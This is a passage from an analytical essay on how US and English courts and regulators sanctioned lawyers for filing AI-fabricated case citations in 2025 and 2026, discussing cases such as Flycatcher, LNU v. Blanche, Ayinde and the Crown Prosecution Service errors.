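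The line between knowingly submitting fabrications and failing to check for them is already thin in some judgments. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the judge found by clear and convincing evidence that Rudy Renfer, then a federal prosecutor, "knowingly submitted a brief containing fabricated quotations", but in the next sentence attributed the errors to his failure to verify an AI tool's draft. Renfer had also been less than candid, which makes the finding easier to defend. The judge used inherent authority and would ordinarily have imposed a serious sanction, but issued only a public reprimand because Renfer had already suffered professionally.

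Courts can avoid the question by relying on their own rules of practice. In the Northern District of California's *Hill v. Workday* (2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang dealt with a discovery letter that cited one nonexistent case and misdescribed a real one. Rule 11 was again unavailable. Lenden Webb, who owned the firm, had neither written nor read the letter. A lawyer he supervised had used Westlaw's AI tool, and Webb recalled a sales representative telling him that the tool could not hallucinate. Kang had already sanctioned that lawyer, and in April 2026 he sanctioned Webb for failing to supervise her. He relied on the court's inherent authority and its local rules, which require lawyers to follow California's professional conduct rules. He made no finding of bad faith.

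Webb had to pay $1,001 himself, take four hours of training, and circulate the order in his firm. Kang probably chose that amount because California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar. He rejected Webb's argument that this was a "single and isolated event", writing that many fake citations are worse than one but that this does not excuse a single fake citation.

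His approach seems sounder than stretching the idea of bad faith. A supervisor who never reads a filing has broken a duty of supervision, and a judge can say so without deciding whether the supervisor was dishonest. But the approach depends on the court having rules that impose this duty. For sanctions under the inherent power alone, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires either wilful conduct or recklessness combined with something more, such as a frivolous argument. Citing a fake case will usually make the argument frivolous, but simple negligence would still not be enough.

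### Lawyers who lied or did it again

Most of the heaviest penalties went to lawyers who made things worse after getting caught. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in the *Flycatcher* trademark suit in New York. In June 2025 he filed a brief in which, by his own count, 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman blamed the cost of legal databases, asked MacMull to check his next draft, and falsely claimed to have already informed the court.

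Failla issued a show-cause order. In his reply, Feldman compared himself to the scribes of Ashurbanipal's library and misattributed to *Mata* a quotation from a law firm's article about the case. Failla told him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his citations. In August, while waiting for his hearing, he filed another brief citing another nonexistent case. He had not checked the citations himself, and explained under oath that he found cases through Google and then ran the brief through three rounds of AI review.

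She found bad faith through conscious avoidance, the doctrine Castel had used against Schwartz. Feldman knew that his method was very likely to produce false citations, and after July he could hardly claim otherwise. On 5 February 2026, under Rule 11 and her inherent power, she struck his filings and entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a trial and only the damages remained to be decided. She also allowed MacMull to claim legal fees from Feldman, both for his bad faith and, under section 1927, for vexatiously multiplying the proceedings.

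The two lawyers in the Ohio case reoffended even sooner. Mary Scott, who was a party as well as a lawyer, had cited at least twelve cases that did not exist or did not remotely support her. H. Leon Hewitt had signed one of the filings without checking it. In mid-January 2026 both apologised to Rice and promised to do better. On 21 January they sent a magistrate judge written mediation statements that were again full of errors. Two cases in Hewitt's statement could not be found as cited, and Scott relied on a case for a proposition that Rice had just told her it did not support. The magistrate judge cancelled the mediation.

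Rice held both in contempt and fined Scott $5,000 and Hewitt $2,500 under Rule 11, which came to $100 for each of the 75 hours the court had spent on the matter. He reported them to Ohio's disciplinary office, asked the chief judge to consider a further penalty for the contempt, and withdrew from the case. He had seen no worse violations of Rule 11 in 46 years on the bench. His largest fine was the same as the one Castel had imposed in 2023, but the contempt finding and the threat to their licences were an escalation.

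In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit dealt with an attempt to cover up fake citations. Mike Singh Sethi had signed a brief for a family seeking asylum that cited two nonexistent cases, *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder*. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote his firm's legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. When his colleague William Rounds noticed the problem, Sethi told the court that the names were typographical errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those cases are real, but they have different volume numbers and do not support most of what he had cited the fake ones for. At the hearing Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible.

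In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit judges inferred that the two lawyers had chosen the nearest real cases to hide where the fake citations had come from. They fined each lawyer $2,500, suspended both from practice before the court for six months, and sent the order to the California bar. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was used and that a lawyer has checked the citations. The judges relied on Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46 and the circuit's own rules, which cover conduct unbecoming a member of the bar and breaches of professional duty. They said prompt disclosure might have led to a lesser penalty.

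The order is published, so it guides every court in the circuit. It requires a competent lawyer to check that the cases exist, but the lawyer "must also read and reason". The judges were concerned about misrepresented authority, which they thought might prove more dangerous than invented cases because it is harder to spot. In a study they cited, between 17 and 33 per cent of the answers given in 2024 by Westlaw and Lexis research tools built for lawyers were fabricated or inaccurate. The judges accepted that the tools may have improved since, but the duty does not depend on the error rate. A lawyer breaks the rules when he signs and files a document containing such a mistake, whether it came from a machine, a junior or himself.

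### Should the client lose?

Affable lost its case because of what its lawyer did. Failla relied on *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), in which the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a claim because the claimant's lawyer had missed a conference with the judge. The Court reasoned that a party chooses his lawyer and so cannot escape the consequences of what the lawyer does or fails to do. Otherwise the opponent, who did not choose the lawyer, would suffer for the misconduct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) presumed that Affable's remedy would be to sue Feldman for malpractice.

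That remedy is limited. Clients who sue their lawyers for losing a case normally have to prove that they would otherwise have won it, so Affable would have to show, at its own expense and against Feldman's opposition, that it would have defeated the trademark claims. Even then, it could collect only if Feldman had insurance or money.

New York judges weigh five factors before ending a case this way: intentional bad faith, harm to the other side, a pattern of misconduct, whether the offender corrected it, and whether he is likely to repeat it. All five counted against Feldman, but none of them concerns what the client knew. Failla wrote that she had carefully considered a lesser sanction, but she did not explain why removing Feldman and giving Affable time to find another lawyer would not have been enough. Her opinion does not suggest that the company knew what he was doing. The missing explanation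 is the weakest part of an otherwise thorough decision, because her own appeals court treats ending a case without considering milder measures as an abuse of discretion.

Rice faced the same choice three weeks later and protected the client. He considered permanently rejecting the motion Scott had filed for herself and her former client, Sandra Collier, which he thought would be a severe but permissible deterrent. Because Collier "should not be penalized", he instead struck the motion and let her refile it with accurate citations. The Ninth Circuit likewise granted the asylum seekers' petition and disciplined their lawyers separately.

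Dismissing a case is easier to justify when the client took part in the misconduct. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months that together contained 15 fake cases and eight fake quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*. When the other side found out, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered only to file a list of corrections if the other side asked for sanctions. In December 2025 Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke, acting under Rule 11, struck the briefs and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. He fined the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $15,500, using an Oregon appeals court's rates of $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation.

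Clarke later ordered Brigandi and his local counsel, Timothy Murphy, to pay the defendants' legal fees as well. Brigandi owed 85 per cent, $80,498.72, and Murphy owed the remaining $14,205.66, according to Hoodline's *AI legal train wreck torches Oregon winery feud* (2026). With the fine, the penalties came to $110,204.38. Murphy argued that he had not worked on the briefs and did not know that the court's rules required him to review them. Clarke called the case a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

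He dismissed the claims because the defendants had accused one plaintiff, Ms Couvrette, of using AI to draft the briefs herself. They called her "a serial self-represented litigator", and nobody contradicted them. Clarke wrote, in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, that the silence of Couvrette and Brigandi "speaks volumes". Couvrette said she would appeal. If she did write the briefs, losing the case is a fair result. But the finding rests on her opponents' accusation and her failure to answer it while her own lawyer faced sanctions and had reasons to stay quiet.

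Under Rule 11, Clarke could end Couvrette's case but, oddly, could not fine her for the false legal arguments. A New York state appeals court had more freedom under state rules in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a foreclosure case with at least 23 fake authorities across five filings. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) reports that the court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fakes and also fined the lawyer and client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. Some of the material seemed to come from the client. Fining a client modestly for his own conduct is easier to defend than ending his case for something his lawyer did.

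### Missing the other side's fakes

In September 2025, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs full of invented quotations and citations. The court treated the appeal as frivolous under the state's appellate rules, reported him to the State Bar, and published the decision to warn lawyers that they must personally read everything they cite. But it refused to award legal fees to the winning side, partly because that side's lawyers seemed not to have noticed the fakes until the court pointed them out, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion*.

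Other courts have since criticised lawyers for the same failure. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a Minneapolis judge who did not sanction a lawyer for failing to check his opponent's cases but found the failure "troubling". The harshest result came in March 2026, in a California dispute over custody of a dog. One lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other lawyer missed them and copied them into a draft order, which the trial judge signed. Her client appealed. The appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases, but held that the client had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

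Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, sees a "slippery slope" in sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Rule 11 supports him, since a lawyer certifies only what he presents. April Dawson, a law school dean who follows these decisions, replies that a lawyer who reads the cases against her client, as she should anyway, will discover that some do not exist. Judges can respect both views by denying fees to lawyers who miss the fakes, without fining them. A lawyer who never noticed the fakes did no extra work because of them, so she has little to recover for them under the causal test in *Goodyear*. MacMull, who found the fakes in *Flycatcher* and wrote to Feldman before telling the judge, was allowed to ask for his fees. In *LNU* the government's lawyers had missed the fake cases, and the Ninth Circuit noted this without criticising them.

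In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi suit over unpaid legal fees from a solar power project, lawyers on both sides filed fake material generated by AI. On 8 June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock found that they had broken Rule 11 and removed all four from the case. She also barred two of them, who had only temporary permission to appear, from her district for two years and imposed fines totalling $8,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* quoted her criticism of their "practice of blindly relying on technology". She cancelled the trial, so both clients had to start again with new lawyers.

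### Are the penalties too heavy?

Artigliere and Hamilton think *Johnson* was an overreaction. The motions were routine and stated the underlying law correctly, and the opponents lost only the time it took to point out the errors. In *Lacey*, where the lawyers had failed twice, nobody was named in the order. In *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy case decided five days before *Johnson*, a lawyer who had filed invented authorities and then withdrew the brief paid $5,500 and took a course. Artigliere and Hamilton quote Judge Rodriguez, who had helped to propose a neutral wording for the Fifth Circuit's rule, as seeing "an overreaction by a lot of judges". He thinks missing an AI's mistake is not very different from missing a first-year lawyer's.

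They would have judges score each case on four factors: the harm done, each lawyer's culpability, how quickly and honestly the lawyers corrected the problem, and what is needed to deter others. Judges could remove a lawyer from the case or refer them to the bar only if several scores were high. The proposed penalties never include deciding the case against the client.

The judges said that fake citations harm courts as well as opponents. Wilner nearly wrote fake law into an order, and Rice lost the equivalent of two working weeks. Kang pointed out that a single fake citation may look isolated to the lawyer who filed it, but a judge with a full docket could not cope if every case had one. He also saw public sanctions as a way to teach the profession about the risk.

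Manasco's argument about deterrence is more open to doubt. A rising number of cases does not prove that fines are too small, because the number of lawyers using AI has also risen. A heavier penalty also cannot deter lawyers who do not know that a draft contains AI text, and two of the three she punished did not know. It can give partners a reason to check work they would otherwise approve unchecked, which is probably the best defence of punishing all three. But that defence does not explain why the signing lawyer deserved the same penalty as the partner who broke the firm's policy.

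Most of the severe decisions of 2026 would pass the critics' test as applied to the lawyers, because Feldman, Scott, Hewitt, Sethi and Rounds all repeated the conduct or lied about it. Lawyers who admit their mistakes early still tend to do better. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, also in Oregon, a firm avoided sanctions after it promptly admitted two fake citations and took its own corrective steps.

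Courts have also continued to impose ordinary penalties alongside severe ones. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, made two lawyers pay more than $100,000 in 2026 over three appeals, using the rule on frivolous appeals and its inherent authority, according to Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. In February a Kansas judge fined lawyers in a patent case $3,000 to $5,000 and revoked permission to appear for the one who took responsibility. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that a Delaware magistrate judge had found that three lawyers breached their professional duties over a brief with fake authorities. Two of them received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local counsel, paid nothing because he had been sent the brief at the last minute and took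 responsibility for it anyway.

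## England and Wales, 2025 and 2026: Ayinde and the cases that followed

Judges in England and Wales have rarely made lawyers pay large sums for fake citations. They usually report the lawyer to a regulator, which decides any punishment. This approach comes from the High Court's June 2025 judgment in *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, two cases it heard together.

### The "cosmetic errors" letter

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority for housing. Haringey Law Centre, a charity with very little money, took his case and instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister. The grounds she wrote and signed cited *El Gendi* and four other cases that do not exist, one of them supposedly from the Court of Appeal. She also wrote that the council had to house him, although under the Housing Act it only "may" do so.

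The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases. Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre, asked Forey for copies that day, the next day and two weeks later, by which time the council was threatening to claim wasted costs. Forey never produced them. She drafted a reply instead, and Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the centre, told Hussain to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it. The email of 5 March called the fake cases "cosmetic errors" that were "easily explained", but declined to explain them.

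Mr Justice Ritchie heard the council's application on 3 April. The council had housed Ayinde by then, so only costs remained in dispute. According to his judgment, Forey told him that she kept copies of cases in a box and a list of what each had decided, and that she had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from the list. He replied that she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist. He could not tell whether she had used AI, but he found that she had included the cases without caring whether they were real. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, required both to be referred to their regulators, and in May sent the case to the judge who handles Hamid matters.

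In the second, much larger case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company over a financing agreement. He had done his own legal research, partly with publicly available AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it in a witness statement without checking it. Mrs Justice Dias had an assistant check the 45 citations the two men had put before her. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to Dias herself, and many of the others lacked the passages quoted from them or were irrelevant to the point they were cited for.

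### Seven powers and seven factors

Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson heard both cases on 23 May and gave judgment on 6 June. They said that when a lawyer breaches a duty to the court, the court can admonish the lawyer publicly, make a costs order or a wasted costs order, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings, or refer the matter to the police.

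These powers were not new, but the judges gave guidance on how to choose among them. Referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts fake citations before a court, whether or not AI produced them. Admonishment alone is unlikely to be enough unless the circumstances are exceptional. Referral to the police should be extremely rare. Otherwise the response depends on the facts, and the High Court named seven factors that are likely to matter. The judges did not go through the factors one by one for each lawyer, but their findings address most of them.

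| Factor | Forey | Abid Hussain |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of enforcing standards | Five fakes, and more in a separate county court case | 18 fakes in an £89.4 million claim |
| How the false material reached the court | Never established; she denied using AI | His client's AI research, which he did not check |
| Immediate, full and truthful explanation | No; her account kept changing | Full admission and apology after the judge's referral |
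| Steps to limit the damage | Never corrected the citations | Reported himself, gave up litigation work, promised training |
| Time and expense | Council's lawyers searched for the cases; two hearings | Court staff checked 45 citations; one Hamid hearing |
| Effect on the litigation | None; the council had already housed Ayinde | None apparent; Dias dismissed the application |
| Justice at proportionate cost | Disputed facts would make a contempt trial difficult | Little left to dispute |

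The lawyers differed most in their explanations. Abid Hussain's own barrister said that his conduct "could not be worse", and the judges thought it extraordinary that a solicitor had relied on his client for legal research, but they believed his account. Forey, who was far more junior, argued that the legal principles were sound and that she had only attached the wrong cases to them. The judges thought this showed "a worrying lack of insight". She had also deleted her list of cases in April, which she said a senior colleague had advised, so nobody could trace where the fake cases had come from.

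### Contempt, and why the court stopped short

The judges thought that Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then denied it in a witness statement that she had signed as true. Either would be a contempt, so they held that her conduct met the threshold for starting contempt proceedings.

The judges gave little weight to a third possibility, which Forey had half raised the evening before the hearing. She might have taken the cases from an AI summary at the top of a page of Google results without realising what it was. Her barrister did not argue this directly and offered no evidence for it. It was more plausible than it sounded, since Google described a nonexistent decision when judges in a later case asked about it. But it might not have cleared her. Ritchie had found that she did not care whether a case was real, which comes close to having no honest belief in it.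 At this stage, the judges also had to ask only whether she might have committed a contempt.

Abid Hussain's conduct did not meet the threshold because the judges were satisfied that he had not realised the cases were fake. They added that a deliberate attempt to deceive Dias with a judgment she had never given "was always going to fail".

They still decided not to start proceedings against Forey, for five reasons. Some of the facts would be hard to settle in the quick procedure used for contempt. A case against her alone could not deal with possible failings by the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work. Ritchie had already criticised her in public and referred her to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. She was extremely junior, apparently out of her depth, and having a difficult time at home and at work. Finally, the judges' main concern was that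 other lawyers should understand the consequences of not checking AI research. They warned that their decision was "not a precedent".

The second reason was part of a wider shift in focus from individual lawyers to the institutions that oversee them. Barristers, solicitors and judges had all had written guidance about chatbots since late 2023 or early 2024, and the judges concluded that more guidance would not be enough on its own. They called on heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise), managing partners and regulators to take practical measures, and said that at future Hamid hearings the court would ask whether these leaders had done so. They had already invited Forey's chambers to the hearing, and its director emailed afterwards to dispute her claim that nobody had supervised her properly. The judges asked the Bar Standards Board to look into this, and asked the Solicitors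 Regulation Authority to look into how Amadigwe had satisfied himself that Forey was competent for the work. They found the paralegal blameless.

This emphasis makes sense, because a pupil whose written work nobody reads will eventually file something wrong, with or without AI. But the court had no obvious sanction of its own for chambers that train their pupils badly. It could ask questions in public, but it needed the regulators to act on the answers.

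### Bandla and MS (Bangladesh)

Mr Justice Fordham had used a stronger power a week before the *Ayinde* hearing. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, a solicitor appealing against a decision to strike him off cited 25 cases that did not exist. The regulator pointed this out well before the hearing, but he neither withdrew nor explained them. When Fordham asked why he should not strike out the appeal, the solicitor answered that his underlying points were sound. Fordham struck out the grounds as an abuse of process. Because the solicitor was appealing on his own behalf, no innocent client was affected, whereas one may have been in *Flycatcher*.

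Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, an immigration barrister, cited a case called *Y (China)* in an appeal against a refusal of asylum. The name was invented, and the reference number belonged to *YH (Iraq)*. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, described what followed in *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025). On 20 June 2025, one of its judges asked Rahman to find the relevant paragraph, and he offered two other cases, neither of which helped. The judges gave him a copy of the *Ayinde* judgment, then two weeks old, and told him to think about his position over lunch. He came back and said ChatGPT had confirmed that *Y (China)* was real and had named the judges who decided it. He later handed the clerk a nine-page printout as proof.

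Four days later he wrote that he had meant to cite *YH (Iraq)*. He admitted only in July that he had used ChatGPT both to draft the appeal and to defend it. The Upper Tribunal thought that the fake case could have swayed the judge who gave permission to appeal.

The tribunal referred Rahman to the Bar Standards Board but did not consider contempt proceedings or a referral to the police appropriate, because he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. That is a good reason as far as the original citation is concerned, but it is less convincing for the rest of his conduct. The judges also found that his letter of 24 June was a dishonest pretence, and he had read *Ayinde* by then. In *Ayinde*, a false denial was one of the two possible grounds for contempt. The different treatment may be because Forey's denial was in a signed witness statement and Rahman's was in a letter, but the tribunal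 did not say so.

### Supervisors, and client papers in ChatGPT

By autumn 2025 the Upper Tribunal was seeing considerably more fictitious authorities than before, despite the publicity for *Ayinde*. It heard two more cases in October and November and decided them together in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" is an appellant's anonymised name.

Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser who was also a solicitor, had cited a case called *Horleston*. He first told the tribunal "unequivocally" that his firm had not used a language model to draft the appeal. After checking his browsing history, he could find no other explanation for the citation and thought he had probably clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident. When the tribunal's judges asked Google's AI who had decided *Horleston*, it gave different names depending on how they phrased the question. All the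 judges it named had plausibly been sitting at the time.

He also admitted that he had put Home Office decision letters and his own draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to summarise or improve them. The judges held that putting such documents into an "open source" tool like ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice secret. They thought that a "closed source" tool such as Microsoft Copilot avoided the risk.

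The worry is reasonable, but the distinction is wrong. ChatGPT is not open source, and typing a letter into it does not publish the letter on the internet. The risk depends on whether the company that runs the tool may keep the text, read it or train on it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority repeated the tribunal's remark in its 2026 warning notice, but added, more accurately, that free and paid tools can both be risky, depending on the provider's terms, the settings and how the system is built.

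In the second case, a solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, brought a claim for a student, Fiza Munir. It relied on four authorities that a judge could not find as cited. Rasheed, who was his firm's compliance officer, said that a trainee had written the grounds. Questioning revealed that the trainee was his brother, whom he also called a "very junior caseworker". A spreadsheet that should have shown who had worked on the case had no entry for it. Rasheed said that someone had deleted the entry in March, three months before the claim began.

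The tribunal held that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own. It reasoned that both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help the junior learn. This is debatable, because a lawyer who typed the question into the chatbot had the better chance of spotting the problem. Artigliere and Hamilton made roughly this objection to punishing all three lawyers equally in *Johnson*. A better argument than the tribunal's is that Rasheed could not say how many other cases his brother had worked on, so one careless supervisor may have put an unknown number of clients at risk.

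The judges referred Rasheed to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. They said they would have referred Mohammed too if he had not already reported himself. The High Court had referred Forey and Abid Hussain even though both had reported themselves. The judges also announced a new claim form on which lawyers must sign to confirm that the authorities they cite are real.

### A small claim in Dudley

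The *Ayinde* approach reached down to the County Court at Dudley in *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), a dispute over the return of some goods. The firm AML Legal had filed three documents for Sabrena Rodney's appeal. The documents misrepresented real cases, citing them under the wrong reference numbers or for points they did not support. They also contained remarks such as "your client was a litigant in person", which sounded like a chatbot talking to a lawyer.

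Judge Grimshaw ordered the two solicitors to explain. He warned them that the question of contempt might arise, told them to consider taking legal advice, and reminded them of their right not to incriminate themselves. Mahmood Hussain, a solicitor since 1995, took full responsibility for a paralegal's research that he had not checked. Kossar Qureshi, the firm's director, said that software had put her name on the skeleton argument (the written summary of a party's case), which the judge struggled to accept. Both produced certificates for an Open University course on generative AI, dated four days before the hearing.

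Grimshaw doubted there was enough evidence of knowledge for contempt, and thought proceedings would be disproportionate anyway. The solicitors had apologised and tightened their procedures, the cases seemed to exist, and the errors had taken up court time but had not affected the appeal. He nevertheless held that admonishment was not enough and referred both solicitors to their regulator. He described the errors as "reckless disregard" for accuracy and, a few paragraphs later, as probably negligent. He should have distinguished the two more carefully, because recklessness and negligence can lead to different answers on contempt.

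### Pinsent Masons

In the best-known case after *Ayinde*, the international law firm Pinsent Masons asked the court to move an insolvency practitioner's cases to a colleague, which judges normally approve without a hearing. Judge Mullen asked what power he had to release the practitioner from liability for the liquidations. The firm's reply of 30 March 2026 quoted rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules as giving him that power. Surprised that he had never noticed the rule, he looked it up and found that it is about something else and that the quoted words appear nowhere in the Insolvency Rules.

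He asked the firm to explain. It answered on 14 April that the passage "was not intended as a direct quotation" but summarised several provisions. In the High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Mullen called this impossible to accept, because the firm had introduced the words with "provides as follows" and a colon. The Law Gazette reported that AI had also helped to produce the second letter.

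Mullen made the lawyers give witness statements and come to court. He found that a junior lawyer, whom he did not name, had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" to the AI, and that a solicitor, Samantha Poulton, and a partner, Steven Cottee, had failed to supervise. According to SCC Online's summary, he attributed the letters to a serious lack of care and judgment, not dishonesty. The judgment was to serve as a public admonishment of the firm and its senior lawyers. Pinsent Masons apologised and referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

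*Verify Before You File* (SCC Online, 2026) reports that he also indicated he might have done no more than make the firm bear the costs if it had explained clearly and apologised after his first challenge. That seems more lenient than *Ayinde*, under which even carelessness is likely to lead to referral. But the mistake was in a letter about an uncontested application, with no opposing party to mislead.

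### The Crown Prosecution Service

In July 2026 it emerged that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales and acts for foreign states in extradition, had also put nonexistent cases before the High Court. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), two people were fighting extradition to Romania. The CPS's written grounds cited two such cases to argue that an old House of Lords decision was still good law. A junior barrister copied the citations into a second document, and the judge who gave permission to appeal had both documents. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reported that the CPS left the cases out of its next skeleton argument but did not mention that they were fake.

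The CPS said that AI was the likely source of the error, but that the main problem was a lawyer's failure to check. It reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. It then had to apologise again because its letter to the court had said that only the other side's barristers had found the error, when its own junior barrister had raised it shortly before them, according to the Law Gazette. Mr Justice Sweeting accepted both apologies and recorded the episode in his judgment. Legal Futures noted that he did not indicate that he had applied the *Ayinde* guidance.

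A second case followed within four months. A boy was challenging the CPS's decision to keep prosecuting him for a rape he allegedly committed when he was 11. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, which does not exist. She said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision of 2009. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference, because what mattered was whether the principles in the record were correct. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) found no explanation in the judgment of how the citation got there and no sign of further action. Nobody has shown that AI was involved.

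The CPS seems to have been treated more leniently than small firms. *Rodney* and the extradition case are the fairest comparison, because in both the lawyers apologised and reviewed their procedures, and their errors did not affect the result. AML Legal had cited real cases and admitted in its replacement skeleton argument that the first contained inaccurate citations, whereas the CPS had cited invented cases and admitted nothing in its skeleton argument. Yet Grimshaw referred two solicitors, while the press reports of the CPS case mention no referral. Ayinde's law centre was also serving the public on very little money, and the High Court said that this made professional standards more important. The prosecutor said that she had meant another case when she cited *R v J*, which is similar to an explanation from Forey that the High Court had called "not credible".

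The CPS's lawyers answer to the same regulators as everyone else, and extradition and prosecution put people's liberty at stake. A judge who thinks an apology is enough in such a case should at least say why the *Ayinde* factors lead there. In the CPS's favour, it checked more of its lawyer's work than AML Legal appears to have done, *Ayinde* makes referral likely but not compulsory, and two decisions by different judges do not prove a policy. Size alone does not seem to have protected anyone. Mullen brought a global firm's lawyers to court to explain two letters, and the firm's self-referral left it in much the same position as Mohammed, a lone adviser.

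### What the regulators did

When an English court refers a lawyer, it leaves punishment to the regulator, so the policy depends on what the regulator then does. Progress has been slow so far. Eighteen months after the *Ayinde* judgment, neither regulator appears to have published an outcome for Forey, Amadigwe or Abid Hussain. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026) reported in February that the Solicitors Regulation Authority was going to investigate both Mohammed and Rasheed.

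The barristers' regulator moved faster in one case. On 21 April 2026, eight months after the tribunal referred Rahman, the chair of the Bar Standards Board's decision-making body suspended an immigration barrister of the same name with immediate effect (Bar Standards Board, 2026). A panel extended the suspension for six months from 18 May, according to the board's *interim suspended barristers* page. The board gave no reason and did not mention AI. The tribunal had also reported Rahman in January 2025, for apparently conducting litigation without authorisation and for doubts about his basic competence, so the fake case may not have been decisive. The suspension is an interim measure until a disciplinary tribunal hears the charges.

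Abhishek Kumar is the only lawyer to have lost his status over AI material, and his case did not come from a court's referral. Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer (someone qualified abroad whom the solicitors' regulator also oversees), was already facing the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal for employing a client who had no right to work. His written defence contained false quotations and citations. When the regulator's barrister pointed them out, he used AI again to write his reply, which also contained false material. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reported in September that the tribunal struck him off and said either offence would have been enough. The case was the tribunal's first about AI hallucinations, and it went quickly because the proceedings were already under way and the evidence was in the tribunal's own file.

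Workload explains part of the delay. The Solicitors Regulation Authority reviewed almost 9,000 reports of possible misconduct in the six months to April 2026, 58 per cent more than two years earlier, according to the New Law Journal's *Misconduct reports soar at SRA* (2026). Legal Futures' *SRA warns profession over AI misuse amidst investigations* said in August that the regulator had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year and that several investigations were continuing. At that rate, roughly one report in 400 concerns AI, and nothing suggests that the regulator has given these cases priority.

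The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice dated 17 August, tells solicitors that relying on an AI tool's output is no defence and that supervisors may be in breach if they miss fake citations. Anyone who ignores the notice risks disciplinary action. The notice is sensible, but it is more guidance, fourteen months after the High Court found that guidance on its own was not working. Some lawyers now report themselves without waiting for a judge to act. In March a barrister reported herself to the Bar Standards Board over AI-invented authorities in a High Court case, according to the Inner Temple Library's *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton* (2026).

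### A threat nobody has carried out

By December 2026 judges had considered contempt for Forey, Rahman and AML Legal's two solicitors and decided against it, as they had earlier for the unrepresented appellants in *Olsen*. Most of these lawyers were careless or ignorant, and carelessness is not contempt, so these decisions do not by themselves show that the threat is empty.

The threat ought to work at a later moment, when someone has spotted the fake and the lawyer is deciding whether to tell the truth. The record there is poor. Rahman had the *Ayinde* judgment in front of him, with its two-year maximum sentence, and four days later he sent a dishonest letter. Mohammed denied using AI three months after *Ayinde*. Both gave a better account once they faced a Hamid hearing, which suggests that having to answer a judge's questions in person has more effect than the remote possibility of prison.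 (Lawyers who own up at once rarely appear in published judgments, so the threat may have worked on some of them unseen.)

The reasons judges give for declining to pursue contempt are a bigger problem. In *Ayinde* one reason was that Forey already faced public criticism and a regulator's investigation, and Grimshaw gave the same reason in *Rodney*. But since *Ayinde* almost every lawyer who cites a fake case can expect both. If they count against contempt, they will do so in nearly every case, and a decision that was "not a precedent" will become one in practice. Judges could avoid this by saying that referral is for careless citations and contempt is for lies told afterwards, and Rahman's letter would have been a good opportunity to say so.

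## Canada, Australia, Singapore and civil-law countries

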